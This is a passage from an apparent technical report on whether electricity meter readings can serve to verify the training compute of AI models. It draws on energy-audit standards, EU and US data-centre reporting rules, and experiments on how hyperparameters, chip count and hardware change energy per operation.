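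EU law also treats an audit as a search for savings. The European Commission's *Interpretative note on Directive 2012/27/EU on energy efficiency* (2013) defines an audit as a way to gain "adequate knowledge of the energy consumption profile" of a site and find cost-effective opportunities to save energy. An auditor can meet that standard without accounting for every kilowatt-hour.

### Baselines, and how to run one backwards

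To claim that a factory saved energy, an auditor has to estimate how much it would have used otherwise. An energy baseline provides that estimate. ISO 50006, the companion standard on indicators and baselines, separates relevant variables, which change routinely (such as output and weather), from static factors, which normally stay the same (such as the installed machines or the number of shifts). The baseline equation includes the relevant variables, but the company has to adjust the baseline if a static factor changes.

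A small factory that makes plastic parts, for example, needs cooling, so its electricity use depends partly on the weather. The auditor measures the weather in cooling degree-days, the number of degrees by which each day's temperature exceeded a fixed level, added up over the month.

| Month | Output (tonnes) | Cooling degree-days | Metered energy (MWh) | Energy from the equation (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
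| April | 400 | 50 | 316 | 310 |
| May | 500 | 100 | 369 | 370 |
| June | 600 | 150 | 436 | 430 |
| July | 400 | 150 | 328 | 330 |
| August | 500 | 100 | 363 | 370 |
| September | 600 | 50 | 408 | 410 |

A least-squares regression finds the equation that makes the squared differences between the last two columns as small as possible in total. For these figures it is:

energy = 100 + 0.5 × output + 0.2 × degree-days

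The factory uses 100 MWh a month regardless of production, plus 0.5 MWh for each tonne it produces and 0.2 MWh for each degree-day. The standard error, the typical gap between predicted and actual use, is 6.6 MWh, or 1.8% of average monthly use. This example uses only six months of data to keep the arithmetic short, but a real baseline would normally cover at least a year.

The next July, the factory makes 540 tonnes in a month with 150 degree-days. The equation predicts 400 MWh, but the meter shows 346. The owner has installed more efficient machines, and the auditor reports a saving of 54 MWh, or 13.5%.

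Two documents are widely used to judge whether such a result is convincing. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) advises that savings should be more than twice the standard error of the baseline, which here is 13 MWh. It also suggests that savings measured at the main meter should normally exceed 10% of baseline use, because smaller savings are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. ASHRAE Guideline 14, from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, allows an uncertainty of up to half of the savings at 68% confidence. The factory comfortably passes these tests on savings. For computer simulations of a building's energy use, Guideline 14 accepts a typical error of up to 15% and an average bias of up to 5% for monthly figures, or 30% and 10% for hourly figures.

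A compute verifier would have the meter reading and the weather but not a trustworthy figure for output. The same equation, rearranged, gives an estimate:

output = (energy − 100 − 0.2 × degree-days) ÷ 0.5

If the machines had not changed and the meter had shown 400 MWh, the rearranged equation would correctly give 540 tonnes. The standard error of 6.6 MWh corresponds to about 13 tonnes, and the fitted coefficients add some further uncertainty. With the new machines, the meter shows 346 MWh and the equation gives 432 tonnes, although the factory made 540. The estimate is 108 tonnes too low because the equation treats the 54 MWh that the auditor counts as a saving as a drop in production.

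The equation relates energy, output and energy per tonne, but a meter measures only energy. An auditor who also knows the output can calculate the energy per tonne, while a verifier who doesn't must assume that it has stayed the same. If it has changed, the verifier's estimate of output will be wrong. The new machines use 0.4 MWh per tonne, 20% less than before, so the estimate is 20% too low. An owner who wanted to hide production could make 675 tonnes with 400 MWh, and the verifier would still calculate 540.

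Ordinary errors also grow when someone uses the equation to estimate output from electricity use. In the month that used 400 MWh, only 270 MWh varied with output. Guideline 14 would allow a 15% error in energy for a monthly simulation, which here is 60 MWh. At 0.5 MWh per tonne, that is an error of 120 tonnes, or 22% of output. A baseline can therefore be accurate enough for managing energy but not for verifying output.

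A data centre's output is measured in FLOP instead of tonnes. Energy per tonne usually changes when a factory buys equipment or changes its product, and an inspector can see a new machine. But energy per FLOP can change when a developer edits a configuration file to use a different number precision or parallel layout. The equation would have to include these settings as what ISO 50006 calls relevant variables, and the verifier would need to know their values for each run.

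The baseline is also fitted to past FLOP figures that usually come from the developer itself, whereas someone weighed the factory's parts and a customer paid for them. If the developer had declared half of its compute for every run, the regression would fit equally well, but it would show twice the true energy per operation and give half the true compute for the next run. The verifier might notice that the implied efficiency was poor for the hardware. To rule out such underreporting, it would need to fit the equation to some runs whose operations it had counted itself.

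### What an auditor checks and what an auditor takes on trust

A competent energy auditor compares the bills with the interval data, multiplies each large machine's power by its running hours, and checks whether the total matches the main meter. The auditor may also put portable meters on the largest loads for a week or two. Comparing the main meter with the known loads, called an energy balance, is probably the most useful technique for a compute verifier, because electricity that enters the building has to go somewhere. If the submeters and known losses explain only 90% of the main meter's reading, either a meter is wrong or a load is missing from the list.

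The auditor takes much of the rest on trust, including production figures, shift patterns, submeter labels, and often the client's account of which weeks were typical. The client usually pays for the audit and wants its advice, so hiding a machine would mainly waste the client's own money. The auditor looks for mistakes and forgotten equipment, and has little reason to suspect that someone arranged the records to mislead.

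A developer near a compute threshold might have a reason to understate its training energy, and an energy balance would not necessarily catch it. Suppose a site's servers used 10 GWh, 7 for training and 3 for answering users' queries, but the operator reported 5 GWh for each. The submeter readings would still add up to the main meter reading, because the operator lied only about what the servers were doing. The verifier's estimate of training compute would be 29% too low.

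Some existing checks assume that the two sides have opposed interests. An energy service company that earns a share of its customer's savings gains from a baseline that is too high, so the parties usually agree in advance on the IPMVP method and how to handle changes. The EU's emissions trading system is a closer comparison, because a factory that reports less carbon dioxide needs fewer allowances. Accredited outside verifiers check each annual report for misstatements above 5% of total emissions, or 2% at sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The operator pays the verifiers, but they must be independent of it, and the authorities can reject the report. Reported emissions can also be checked against fuel invoices, using a fixed amount of carbon per unit of each fuel, but AI training has no equally stable factor for converting electricity into compute.

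A verifier dealing with a possibly dishonest operator would have to change normal audit practice by choosing which rooms and circuits to examine, putting its own seals on the submeters, and arriving before the operator had time to rearrange the workload. It would also have to inspect the servers or their logs to tell training from other work, because electricity meters don't record the purpose of a computation.

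### Which EU duties a training run would trigger

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires large energy users in any industry to have energy audits or management systems. *Changes to energy audit and management obligations*, a guide by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, gives two thresholds based on average annual use of all kinds of energy over the previous three years. An enterprise that used more than 85 terajoules (TJ) must have an energy management system by 11 October 2027. One that used more than 10 TJ and has no such system had to carry out an energy audit by 11 October 2026, must repeat it every four years, and must publish an action plan after each audit. *Mandatory energy audits and energy management systems (I005)*, a June 2026 entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, gives the same thresholds and dates for Slovakia.

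The European Commission's guidance on these duties (2024) refers to ISO 50001 for management systems and EN 16247-1 for audits. An energy-efficiency auditor is therefore currently the outsider most likely to have legal access to a developer's electricity records in Europe, though not for the purpose of measuring training compute.

| | TJ | GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Audit level, per year | 10 | 2.8 |
| Example run of 10^25 FLOP | 29 | 8.1 |
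| Management-system level, per year | 85 | 23.6 |
| Same conversion for 10^26 FLOP | 292 | 81 |

A company that performed the example run every year and used no other energy would exceed the audit level but not the management-system level. If it performed the run only once in three years, its average would be 9.7 TJ a year, just under the audit level of 10 TJ. A single run of 10^26 FLOP in three years would average 97 TJ a year, above both levels. Any developer that trains models of this size also uses energy for experiments and users' queries, so it would probably use well over 10 TJ a year if it owned its data centres. If it rented them, the energy might count towards the landlord's total instead. A run outside the EU would not count under these rules, even though the AI Act covers the resulting model if the developer places it on the EU market.

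The data-centre rules apply to individual sites. Under the 2024 regulation, a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. At a rated power of 10.2 kW per server, 500 kW is enough for about 49 H100 servers, or 392 chips. At 40% MFU, those chips would take about two years to perform 10^25 operations, so almost any EU site that could train a model with that much compute in a reasonable time has to report.

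The operator's report includes total energy, IT energy and energy from back-up generators. A verifier could use these figures to calculate the site's PUE and an upper limit on its training energy for the year. But if the site in the example drew 11.6 MW all year, it would use about 101 GWh, and the 29-day run would be only 8% of the reported total. A landlord that rents space to several companies reports one figure for the building, and the regulation lets it collect its customers' data anonymously.

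Operators must also report the capacity of their servers, but this figure is not a reliable guide to training compute. The regulation bases it on SERT, a general server benchmark, and allows operators to look up the score by the model of the central processor. Most of the arithmetic in AI training happens on separate accelerator chips, so two servers could have similar scores even if one did far more training work.

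The European Commission and the member state where the site is located can see the figures for each data centre but must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages, which the Commission publishes on an online dashboard. No article of the 2024 regulation requires an outsider to verify what operators submit. An AI regulator that obtained a site's report would therefore have another declaration by the operator, though one made for a different purpose and harder to alter afterwards. A false figure would also have to match the utility's bills if anyone compared them.

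The Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*, the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. Linklaters, describing the revised draft of July 2026 in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, expected the scheme to apply from 15 August 2027. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, objected on behalf of the technology industry association CCIA that the scheme takes too little account of differences in design and location. Climate affects PUE, so a poor rating may partly reflect a hot summer. The complaint matters less to a verifier, who needs the actual overhead and not a fair comparison between operators.

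Minimum performance standards for data centres may follow. The European Commission's consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

### The American survey proposed in November 2026

The United States has had much less data. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) found no binding federal energy standards specific to the operation of private data centres as of May. According to the Service's 2025 report of the same title, an earlier voluntary pilot survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, covered 50 data centres and drew nine respondents.

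The agency tried again in March 2026, announcing three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centres (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) described the pilots as preliminary to a mandatory national survey. The pilot questions cover annual electricity use, PUE and on-site generation, which a compute verifier would also need to calculate a site's IT energy from its total energy.

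On 27 November 2026, EIA published a Federal Register notice proposing an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, on Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours on average, and plans to start in 2027 with data for the previous year. Comments are open until 26 January 2027. The notice does not settle whether companies would have to respond or list the questions.

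One megawatt of rated power is enough for about 780 H100s, which would need roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40% MFU, so the size limit would leave out few sites of interest. Confidentiality is the larger obstacle. EIA would publish only aggregate figures under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which also restricts the use of individual answers to statistical purposes unless the respondent consents. A state regulator in California or New York could not simply ask EIA for a developer's form and compare it with the declared compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), written before the notice, argues for mandatory reporting with a more detailed breakdown, which would be more useful for this purpose than national totals.

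Reports from utilities would be more independent than a survey of operators, and some may be coming. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill that Congress passed on 1 December. The bill would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of electricity suppliers. According to the same report, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The example run, at 11.6 MW, would be far too small for that register. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP could be left out, since 81 GWh over 100 days averages only 34 MW.

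## Controlled experiments on hyperparameters and training energy

Researchers can find out how much a setting affects operations per joule by training the same model repeatedly, changing only that setting, and measuring the energy. Most researchers who do this want to save electricity, so they report kilowatt-hours but not operations. For a fixed model, however, a reader can usually tell from the dataset and number of epochs whether the operations changed.

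### Epochs and learning rate on five small image models

*Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies five small image-recognition models with published default settings. Three read handwritten digits, one sorts small photographs into ten categories, and one identifies pedestrians. For each model, the researchers changed three hyperparameters, one at a time, to five random values each. They trained every version five times, producing 375 trained models, all on one server with a single GeForce RTX 3080, a chip made for gaming computers.

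In all five models, they varied the number of epochs by up to 25% and the learning rate by up to tenfold, in either direction. The last hyperparameter depended on the model and was either weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small), gamma (which controls how fast the learning rate falls during training) or a threshold specific to one of the digit models.

The energy figures came from two software tools. One read counters in the server's main processor that estimate the energy used by the processor and memory, and the other read the power sensor on the graphics chip (GPU) once a second. Neither tool covers fans, disks or losses in the power supply, which a wall meter would record.

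The researchers used Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together but not by how much. The table gives the number of models with a statistically significant correlation.

| Hyperparameter | Models tested | Processor energy | Memory energy | GPU energy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 5 | 5 positive | 5 positive | 4 positive | 5 positive |
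| Learning rate | 5 | None | 1 negative | 3 negative | 1 negative |
| Gamma | 2 | 1 negative | 1 negative | 1 negative | None |
| Weight decay | 2 | None | 1 positive, 1 negative | None | None |
| Threshold | 1 | None | None | 1 positive | None |

Operations rise in proportion to epochs, so the result for epochs supports using energy as a proxy for compute. All 25 changes to the number of epochs significantly altered processor energy, raising it in 14 cases and lowering it in 11. Accuracy was no worse in nine of those 11 cases, which Wang and colleagues count as greener models. For compute verification, the relevant result is that these nine runs used less compute and their energy readings fell accordingly.

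The learning rate is a better test, because it does not change the number of operations when the number of epochs is fixed. The learning rate varied by a factor of up to 100, while the number of epochs varied by a factor of at most 1.7. Even so, the learning rate had no significant link to processor energy in any model.

In three models, higher learning rates were linked to lower GPU energy, which is harder to interpret. In one of them, training also took less time at higher learning rates. In the other two, training time had no significant link to learning rate, so the chip may have drawn less power. One possible reason is that a high learning rate can leave many of a network's intermediate values at zero, which can take less energy to process. In the A100 figures that Karfakis and colleagues use, a matrix operation on padding zeros takes 0.37 picojoules, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary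 one. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate the influence of each hyperparameter. The coefficients range from 0.71 to 0.99 for epochs and from −0.12 to 0.42 for the learning rate. The 0.71 and 0.42 come from one model, for which the regression explained only 53% of the variation. Without that model, the ranges are 0.93 to 0.99 for epochs and −0.12 to 0.02 for the learning rate. The coefficients look standardised, so 1 would be close to a perfect relationship, but they do not state which energy measure the regression predicts.

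The paper has other inconsistencies. The regression covers six models, but the abstract and the main correlation table cover five. The paper's opening example describes a lower learning rate saving about 1.6 kilojoules of GPU energy on one of the digit models, but the correlation table links lower rates to higher GPU energy for the same model. The saving is also tiny, about what a 320-watt chip uses in five seconds. Separate tables for six models show the same overall pattern, linking epochs to GPU energy in all six and lower learning rates to higher GPU energy in three. The finding on epochs therefore seems reliable, but the direction of any learning-rate effect seems uncertain.

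### When two models share a machine

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment "in parallel", meaning that they trained two different models on one server at the same time. In most other research on training, the term means splitting one model's training across many chips. When two models share a server, it is hard to tell how much of the energy each one used. That problem doesn't arise when a single model is split across chips, but splitting can change the energy per operation.

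The main results cover four pairs of models, and the number of epochs still correlated with processor, memory and GPU energy in every pair. The regression covers ten pairs and gives weaker coefficients for epochs than before, from 0.44 to 0.96. The lowest comes from a pair whose models each had a coefficient of about 0.97 when trained alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters affect energy use more when models share a machine. The measurements do not establish this, because the tools measure the energy used by the entire processor and GPU, including energy used by the model running in the background. If the model under test takes 10% longer, the reading also includes 10% more of the background model's energy.

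More precise instruments would not solve the problem of dividing energy between jobs that share a chip. Suppose that job A uses 300 watt-hours alone and job B uses 200, but together they use 450 because they share the chip's static power. A's share is 250 if B is assigned its usual 200, 300 if A is assigned its own usual amount, and 270 if the total is divided in proportion to what each job uses alone. Each method is defensible, but the highest figure for A is 20% above the lowest. The verifier would also need to know what each job uses alone, which only the operator could readily supply. If both jobs contribute to the same model, the verifier can use the total without dividing it.

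### Training to a target accuracy

Developers often train until a model is good enough rather than for a fixed number of epochs. *The Power of Training* (Geißler, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this case, reported that poor settings could use up to five times as much energy as the best ones to reach the same accuracy. If this difference came entirely from energy used per operation, metered electricity would be almost useless for estimating compute.

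The researchers trained one model to recognise faces and another to classify physical activities from body-worn sensors. They tried four batch sizes, from 64 to 4,096, with four learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They ran all 16 combinations twice on each of three chips: an H100, an A100 and an RTX 3090. Training continued until accuracy had reached 80% and then gone 40 epochs without improving, so the final accuracies were similar but not identical.

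Every epoch of a given task takes the same number of operations. Training for more epochs therefore takes more compute, and a run that uses more energy per epoch uses more energy per operation.

The learning rate had no recognisable effect on energy per epoch. The lowest rate used more total energy because it needed more epochs, and the highest was too large for training to converge properly. Batch size changed the energy per epoch. Small batches of sensor data left the chips partly idle, so larger batches were more efficient, but for the much larger face images the smallest batch was the most efficient.

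Geißler and colleagues show their 16 combinations only in charts, but a table from a related experiment shows how much the number of epochs alone can change energy use. They trained the face model to recognise facial attributes, identities, or both at once. On the H100, training on attributes took 358 epochs on average at 47.9 milliwatt-hours each, about 17 watt-hours in total. Training on both took 85 epochs at 48.3 milliwatt-hours each, about 4 watt-hours in total. Energy and epochs both differed by a factor of 4.2, so extra computation explains almost the whole gap in energy.

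These are averages over different tasks, so they cannot be used to divide the fivefold gap exactly between extra computation and wasted electricity. For the face model, they suggest that most of the gap could be extra computation. If the worst setting needed four times as many epochs, using just 25% more energy per epoch would make the total five times as large. For the sensor model, batch size had the larger influence on total energy, so more of the gap was probably wasted electricity. That network has only about 141,000 parameters, far too few to use an H100 fully.

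Energy use also depended on the chip. Training the face model for one epoch took about 81 milliwatt-hours on the RTX 3090, 1.7 times as much as on the H100, for the same operations. The A100 used slightly less than the H100, presumably because the job was too small to benefit from the newer chip.

### When one model is spread over more chips

In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) tested the more common kind of parallel training at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each chip had a full copy of the model and processed a different part of each batch, and the chips combined their proposed adjustments to the model after each step. One of the two models was FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. The energy figures in the table cover the GPUs and main processors of the H100 servers.

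| H100s | Examples per chip per step | Total batch size | Energy (kWh) | Running time (hours) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 116 | 105 | 421 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 145 | 32 | 516 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 174 | 21 | 663 |

Huber and colleagues do not report FLOP, but the number of operations should be almost equal because each run trained the same network on the same weather records for 80 epochs. The 32-chip run doubled the total batch size, so it took half as many steps. Only small parts of the computation differ, such as the parameter updates that every chip repeats on its own copy. The 32-chip run therefore used 51% more energy for about the same compute, and operations per joule fell by 34%. Three repeats of another FourCastNet run varied by only about 4%, so the increase is well outside ordinary variation.

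There are two likely causes. Each server holds four chips, so the 4-chip run had no network delays between servers. Each of its chips also processed four examples at a time, compared with one in the larger runs. From 16 to 32 chips, energy rose by 20% even though the work per chip stayed the same, which suggests that coordination alone used a lot of energy.

Average power per chip stayed between 0.26 and 0.28 kW, so chip-hours rose by 57%, only slightly more than electricity use. A verifier who assumed the same utilization for all three runs would have made about the same error using the developer's log of chip-hours as using a meter.

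For the other model, the image classifier ResNet-50, using more GPUs raised GPU energy much less. Training for 100 epochs took 17.6 kWh of GPU energy on one A100 and 20.3 kWh on 256, an increase of 15%. However, the single-GPU run kept both of the server's CPUs on throughout, and they used 18.9 kWh, more than the GPU. With four GPUs in the server, training finished sooner and the CPUs used 6.7 kWh. The CPUs' reported shares of total energy, 49% and 27%, imply that the total fell from about 39 to 25 kWh. A submeter on the server would record that difference, although the number of operations stayed the same.

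ResNet-50 also provides the strongest evidence for the proxy. Huber and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the number of chips, from 4 chips to 256, which multiplied the compute by 64. With the work per chip held constant, energy stayed close to 0.0235 watt-hours per image in the dataset. When they held the total batch size constant, so that each chip processed less as more were added, energy per image rose by 18% between 4 and 16 chips and by 9% between 32 and 256.

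On the full dataset, increasing the batch size eventually raised the model's error rate, from about 28% to 42% at the largest size, although the number of operations was the same. Electricity use can indicate how much computing a developer did, but not how well the developer used it.

Trained models show a similar pattern. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter language model used almost the same energy for the same work on one GPU as on two. Energy use then rose significantly with more GPUs, as communication took up more of the time.

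### Newer experiments on language models

The largest recent set of controlled runs on language models supports a close link between energy and operations. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which continue the training of an existing model. The main runs each used four identical chips, of one of four Nvidia types. The researchers found that the energy of each training step closely followed the calculated FLOP, and they summarised the relationship as:

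energy per token ≈ a × active parameters + b × text length + c ÷ tokens per step

The first two terms correspond to operations. The third is a fixed amount of energy for each step, which makes up a smaller share of the total as the step processes more tokens. To test the formula, the researchers left out all the runs at one batch size, text length or model size, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the energy used by the runs they had left out. The predictions agreed closely with the measurements.

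The constants a, b and c depend on the hardware and on how the software runs the job. A verifier could therefore rely on the form of the equation but would have to determine the constants for each site. The measurements also come from the chips' own sensors, which on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the running time.

Some fine-tuning methods do change the energy per operation. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. QLoRA also stores the frozen parameters in 4 bits to save memory, but the chip must expand them before each calculation. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, QLoRA was slower and used more energy than either LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning. Go reports that LoRA was more than ten times as efficient as full training. Fewer operations can explain only a little of that gain, because LoRA still needs about two-thirds of the usual operations per token. Less communication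 between chips probably accounts for much of the rest, but the LoRA and full-training runs also used different datasets, so the comparison is only approximate.

In *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older and smaller language model, on up to four RTX 2080 Ti chips. Across 410 configurations, his regression implies that doubling the compute raises energy use by only about 15%, which looks much worse for the proxy. If that held for large runs, a developer could multiply its compute many times with little increase in its metered electricity.

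There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The study averages energy over epochs but generally counts FLOP per training step. Doubling the batch size doubles the operations in each step but halves the number of steps in an epoch, so energy per epoch would stay the same even if electricity were perfectly proportional to compute. The regression also includes separate terms for memory traffic and efficiency, which absorb some of the effect of compute. The efficiency term is doubtful because its formula for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations between chips, implies that two chips run 7.7 times as fast as one.

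The study's direct comparisons are more useful. Using more chips raised total energy even though training finished sooner. At the same compute, tensor parallelism used more energy than dividing the data and stored parameters among the chips. Zoubeirou a Mayaki is therefore right that FLOP alone cannot predict energy, but the 15% figure should not be used to convert between the two.

On larger models, the choice of layout can matter even more. Go trained Mixtral-8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 141 billion parameters, on 32 H200s. One layout kept most of the traffic between experts inside each server and trained the model more than twice as efficiently as the best baseline layout, even though the chips had to do extra work, recomputing intermediate results so that everything fitted into memory. Karfakis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated training a 70-billion-parameter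 model on 64 A100s. Doubling the chips' memory, memory speed or arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of the energy if the layout stayed the same. Doubling the memory and changing the layout saved 28%.

### Which differences would mislead a verifier

The comparisons below put the changes in energy beside the changes in operations, using the measurements from Huber and colleagues and Geißler and colleagues.

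| Comparison | Operations | Energy | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with 64 times the data, on 64 times as many chips | × 64 | About × 64 | Almost unchanged |
| Face model, 358 epochs instead of 85 | × 4.2 | × 4.2 | Almost unchanged |
| FourCastNet on 32 H100s instead of 4 | Same | × 1.5 | 34% lower |
| FourCastNet on 64 A100s instead of 16 | Same | × 1.4 | 30% lower |
| ResNet-50 on one GPU instead of four, whole server | Same | About × 1.6 | About 36% lower |
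| Face model on an RTX 3090 instead of an H100 | Same | × 1.7 | 41% lower |

Longer training and more data don't change the conversion from metered electricity to training compute. The number of chips, the type of chip and how the developer uses the server can each change it by a third or more, which is around the top of the 17–35% error estimated for a typical conversion.

Most of the settings that weaken the link between electricity and compute waste electricity, so they cause a verifier to overestimate compute and cannot be used to hide it. Underestimates are more worrying, and they can occur when the verifier takes the number of operations per unit of electricity from a less efficient run. If the verifier had used the figure from the 32-chip FourCastNet run, for example, the 4-chip run would have contained 51% more operations than estimated. A verifier who used the most efficient run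 known for that hardware would instead tend to overestimate compute, and could treat the result as an approximate upper limit.

These experiments are far smaller than the training runs the laws address. The largest FourCastNet run in the first comparison used 174 kWh, while the worked example of 10^25 FLOP used 6.8 GWh of IT energy, about 39,000 times as much. Small networks leave powerful chips idle more often than large language models do, so these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of batch size. They may not exaggerate the loss from coordination, since Fernandez and colleagues found a similar loss on up to 2,048 H100s.

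## Power measurements on AI servers during training

A server with eight H100 chips draws about four times as much power when training a language model as when idle, so a meter can clearly show whether the server is working. Power draw is a much less reliable measure of how fast the server is computing. The best methods now predict electricity use from a known workload to within a few per cent, but an error of that size can lead to a very large error when a verifier estimates the workload from electricity use.

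### Power and utilization on single chips

Enskat and Wiesner tested one chip at a time: Nvidia's A100, L40, L4, Quadro RTX 5000 and RTX 4070 Ti, and AMD's MI210. They trained small language models (up to about 3 billion parameters) at three number precisions, seven batch sizes and two text lengths, and repeated each combination four times. They measured power with the chips' own sensors. For two of the chips, they also metered the whole machine, whose power rose linearly with the sensor reading, with a constant gap for the other components. A submeter on a server should therefore register much the same changes as the chip's sensor.

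Enskat and Wiesner fitted straight lines relating power to MFU, with slopes from 1.21 watts per percentage point on the MI210 to 4.49 on the A100. With one line per chip, the average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. With a separate line for each precision and batch size, the error was about 1%, close to the variation between repeats of the same run. Text length made no measurable difference. They calculated the 1% on the same data they used to fit the lines, so predictions for a new workload would probably be somewhat worse.

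The single line fails at a batch size of 1. A chip processing one example at a time spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so it does little arithmetic but still draws a lot of power. MFU fell below 1.3% on all six chips, while power stayed at 49–64% of its level at batch size 128 on five of them and at 90% on the L4.

| Chip | MFU at batch 1 | MFU at batch 128 | Watts at batch 1 | Watts at batch 128 | Increase in operations per joule |
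|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.4% | 28.1% | 189 | 307 | About 40 times |
| L40 | 0.4% | 31.8% | 200 | 315 | About 45 times |
| L4 | 0.5% | 22.3% | 63 | 70 | About 40 times |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 0.8% | 35.5% | 111 | 201 | About 25 times |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 0.3% | 14.9% | 97 | 169 | About 30 times |
| MI210 | 1.2% | 44.3% | 72 | 148 | About 18 times |

The last column divides the change in MFU by the change in power, and is approximate because the MFU figures at batch size 1 are rounded. The A100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion FLOP/s. If the averages in the table held for 16-bit training, the chip would perform about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per joule at batch size 128 and 6.6 × 10^9 at batch size 1. A verifier who applied the batch size 128 figure to a run at batch size 1 would overestimate its compute about fortyfold.

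Even within the normal range of batch sizes, the line is less accurate for estimating MFU from power than for predicting power from MFU. On the A100, the average error of 11% is about 33 watts at batch size 128. At 4.49 watts per point, that corresponds to 7 points of MFU, so a chip running at 28% could be estimated at 21% or 35%. The L4 has the smallest error in predicted power, 3.5%, but its power is almost useless for estimating its compute, because its draw rises by only 7 watts between batch sizes 1 and 128 and a 3.5% error is 2.5 watts.

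If the verifier knew the precision and batch size, a 1% error in the A100's power would correspond to less than one point of MFU. However, the verifier would have to get both settings from the operator.

### Eight-chip H100 servers

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power of a complete H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, using the power distribution units in its rack. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle and 7.97 kW during a stress test that kept the GPUs multiplying matrices. Loading the CPUs as well raised the draw to 8.43 kW, well below the rated 10.2 kW.

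Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with results that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In MLPerf training runs, training stops when the model reaches a set quality level.

| Training run | Servers | Average power per server (kW) | Share of rated power | Duration (hours) | IT energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | 7.67 | 75% | 0.95 | 465 |
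| Llama, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 64 | 5.91 | 58% | 0.03 | 12.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 8 | 7.73 | 76% | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 1 | 6.78 | 66% | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 13 billion (Brookhaven) | 1 | 7.79 | 76% | 8 | 62 |
| ResNet, batch size 3,200 | 8 | 6.36 | 62% | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| ResNet, batch size 3,200 | 1 | 6.76 | 66% | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| ResNet, batch size 4,096 (Brookhaven) | 1 | 5.76 | 56% | 5.25 | 30 |
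| ResNet, batch size 512 (Brookhaven) | 1 | 4.60 | 45% | 26.8 | 123 |

No run averaged more than 76% of rated power. The three highest averages, all from language model runs, are within 2% of one another, which supports using about 7.7 kW for a busy server.

The two Brookhaven ResNet runs differed only in batch size. Both trained the same image classifier for 200 epochs on the same 50,000 small images, so they took essentially the same number of operations. The larger batch raised average power by a quarter but cut the running time to a fifth, so operations per joule rose fourfold. The slower run used 93 kWh more than the faster one. Idle power over the extra hours accounted for 40 kWh of this. The other 53 kWh came from power above the idle level, so a verifier could not correct the compute estimate by subtracting idle power alone.

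A fourfold difference is unlikely in a large language-model run, because both of these runs used very little of the server's computing capacity. The operation count that Newkirk and colleagues give for each step implies that all 200 epochs took about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, which eight H100s at peak rate could perform in about one second. Their formula may undercount, because it scales down a figure for larger images. Even if the true count were a hundred times higher, the faster run would have had an MFU below 1%, yet it drew three-quarters as much power as language-model training.

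Latif and colleagues list average GPU utilization of 77% for that run and 36% for the slower one. GPU utilization, which many operators log, is the share of time the chip is doing anything, including waiting for memory. Enskat and Wiesner found that it stayed at 100% on the MI210 at every batch size. An inspector given these logs could easily mistake utilization for MFU and overestimate the compute many times over.

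### Estimating compute from a server's power

Newkirk and colleagues used the measurements to build a model that predicts power from computation. For language models, it is:

power in kW = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

x is the number of operations that each server performs in one training step, and the logarithm is to base 10. Multiplying the predicted power by a run's measured duration gives an estimate of the run's energy, with an average error of 11.4%. Estimates based on the rated power of the chips alone were off by 27%, and those based on the rated power of the whole server were off by 37%. On four runs that Newkirk and colleagues had not used for fitting, the model's error was 5.4%. They left the batch-512 ResNet run out of the final fit because they considered it unrepresentative, so the model describes servers that are reasonably busy.

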